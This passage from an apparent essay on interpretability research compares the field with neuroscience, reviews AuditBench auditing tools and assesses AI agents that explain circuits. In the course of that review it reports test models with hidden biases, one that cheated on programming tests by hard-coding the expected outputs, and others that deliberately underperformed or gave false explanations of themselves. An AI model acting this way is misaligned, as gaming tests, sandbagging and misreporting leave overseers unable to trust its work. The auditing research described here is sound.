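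Tools for examining or altering the models' internal activity did worse overall, though they helped with some of the easier models. For instance, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with another internal tool that describes activity in words, and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

These results don't show that examining a model's internals is pointless. The prompting tools worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and such models tend to reproduce those documents. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

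### Which of the neuroscientists' advice holds up

The BRAIN Initiative argued that tools should come first because there was a scale of brain activity that nobody could record. Artificial networks have no such gap, so a new interpretability tool is usually a new way to analyze numbers that researchers could already read. Some findings did depend on new tools. Anthropic used transcoders to trace a model's steps from Dallas to Austin, and relevance patching, introduced in 2025, helped most in the test of hidden rules. But a simpler, older calculation gave much of the same benefit in that test, predicting 77.9 percent of cases when the models had not been trained to explain themselves. The neuroscience argument for tools therefore applies to artificial networks mainly as an argument for better analysis.

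Frégnac's worry that techniques determine which questions researchers ask applies fairly well to interpretability research. Vilas and colleagues point out that many researchers start with small problems in small networks because the available tools can handle them, then assume that the approach will scale. Zhong and colleagues chose their Gemma model partly because autoencoders and circuit-tracing software already existed for it. Circuit researchers also often reuse a few tasks, especially predicting the name that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Shared tasks make results comparable, as the International Brain Laboratory's founders argued, but they become a problem when researchers assume that a method tuned on such sentences will explain how a model plans a cyberattack.

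AuditBench gives some support to Krakauer and colleagues' advice to study behavior first, because its most productive tools were those that drew out more varied behavior. The auditing agent also struggled to use internal evidence when it lacked a good idea of the behavior to look for. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The autoencoder identified features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and usually missed the cheating.

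This evidence is indirect, because neither AuditBench nor Pando compared internal explanations made with and without first studying behavior. Behavior can also mislead. When Zhong and colleagues' models gave false explanations, an auditor who relied on those explanations did slightly worse than one who ignored them.

### What problem does a language model solve?

Marr would have asked for a computational theory of a language model, and "it predicts text" is a poor one. It describes the model's initial training but is too general to explain any particular circuit, just as knowing that natural selection favors survival is not enough to work out that an owl compares the arrival times of sounds.

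Vilas and colleagues show how to be more specific about a single ability, recalling facts. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The problem is then to complete a partial fact:

(France, capital, ?) → (France, capital, Paris)

In one proposed procedure for naming the capital of France, the model raises the scores of words associated with France, such as "Paris" and "wine", and of words associated with capitals, such as "Paris" and "Rome". It also raises the scores of words associated with the combination of the two, then adds up the scores and picks the word with the highest total. A researcher can then look for components that carry out each step, which is more useful than knowing only where facts are stored. Earlier researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but found that the location was a poor guide to where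 they could successfully edit a fact.

The definition might still not describe what the model does, because it requires a true answer and a model trained on human writing might instead recall what people usually write. The true answer and the usual answer are the same for the capital of France but differ for a popular misconception, so researchers could use misconceptions to test which problem the model is solving. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate problems for everything a large model does.

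The field also lacks an agreed standard for an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) states that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". It proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying what that interpretation is. Two interpretations count as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, which makes multiple realizability part of the definition rather than an obstacle. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise lists evaluation and ontology (what the basic units of explanation are) among the field's open problems, so some of the missing pieces are conceptual.

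Simon and colleagues look for theory in a different place, the process of learning. This is close to the level that Poggio added to Marr's framework. They call their proposed theory "learning mechanics" and expect it to do for interpretability roughly what physics does for biology. They point to five kinds of progress:

- simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly with mathematics;
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that are easier to analyze;
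- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a model's performance to its size and data;
- theories of training settings, such as how large each update should be;
- patterns that recur across very different networks.

These are good reasons to expect a general theory of how networks learn. But like thermodynamics, the theory mainly describes averages and other coarse statistics. It might accurately predict a model's overall error without explaining why the model deceived a particular user. Simon and colleagues don't expect it to describe everything, but they hope it will give interpretability a firmer foundation.

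### AI agents and the case for scale

The strongest argument for scaling up interpretability is that experiments are cheap and fast. The International Brain Laboratory took eight years to publish its main map. An interpretability researcher can have an idea, test it on a network and discard it within minutes. AI agents can now do much of this work, so the field could try far more ideas than its human researchers have time for. If researchers and agents test enough of these ideas well, they might find the missing concepts through trial and error.

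Some of the evidence from 2026 is encouraging. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 of the InterpBench networks, with the relevant components already identified. For each component, an agent observed its activity, proposed what it did, and tested the proposal by intervening. The best agent at this task classified 79 percent of components correctly, and another correctly described the overall task of 83 percent of the networks. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a model trained in the ordinary way, one agent explained eight of ten components correctly and the other two partly.

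The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. The stronger agents usually based their proposals on what they had observed, but their tests often didn't check the whole claim, or the code didn't run. When Khan and colleagues let a general coding agent work without their fixed procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four, it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. More such proposals would leave researchers with more claims to check.

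Comparing agents with human experts is difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain circuits from six published analyses. The agent made 6,382 tool calls and seemed competitive with the experts, but it did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The model behind both systems could also reproduce the published circuit for the Mary and John task from memory. Both systems did much worse on that task when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, so memory alone doesn't explain their performance there.

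Some of the experts' answers were doubtful as well. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment. In a wider sample of text, the head attended most to that position only 42 percent of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the published label could have been right. Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need an expert, which is to swap the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should barely change. This can show that heads belong together, but not what they do.

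Zhong and colleagues ran the most direct test of fast trial and error. They told an AI research agent to improve on the existing methods for discovering their models' hidden rules. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for roughly $600. The best variant correctly predicted 1 to 2 percentage points more cases than relevance patching, a gain mostly within the margin of error, and was somewhat better at identifying which facts mattered. The improvements came from combining known methods and organizing their output better. The agent tried autoencoder features, attention and other internal signals, but found no new source of useful information.

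That was one agent working for about a day, and companies have since released stronger models than those in any of these studies. Newer agents will probably write fewer broken tests and may produce better ideas. To benefit from them, researchers will need test networks whose answers the agents can't have memorized, and scoring methods that don't rate the wrong circuit above the right one.
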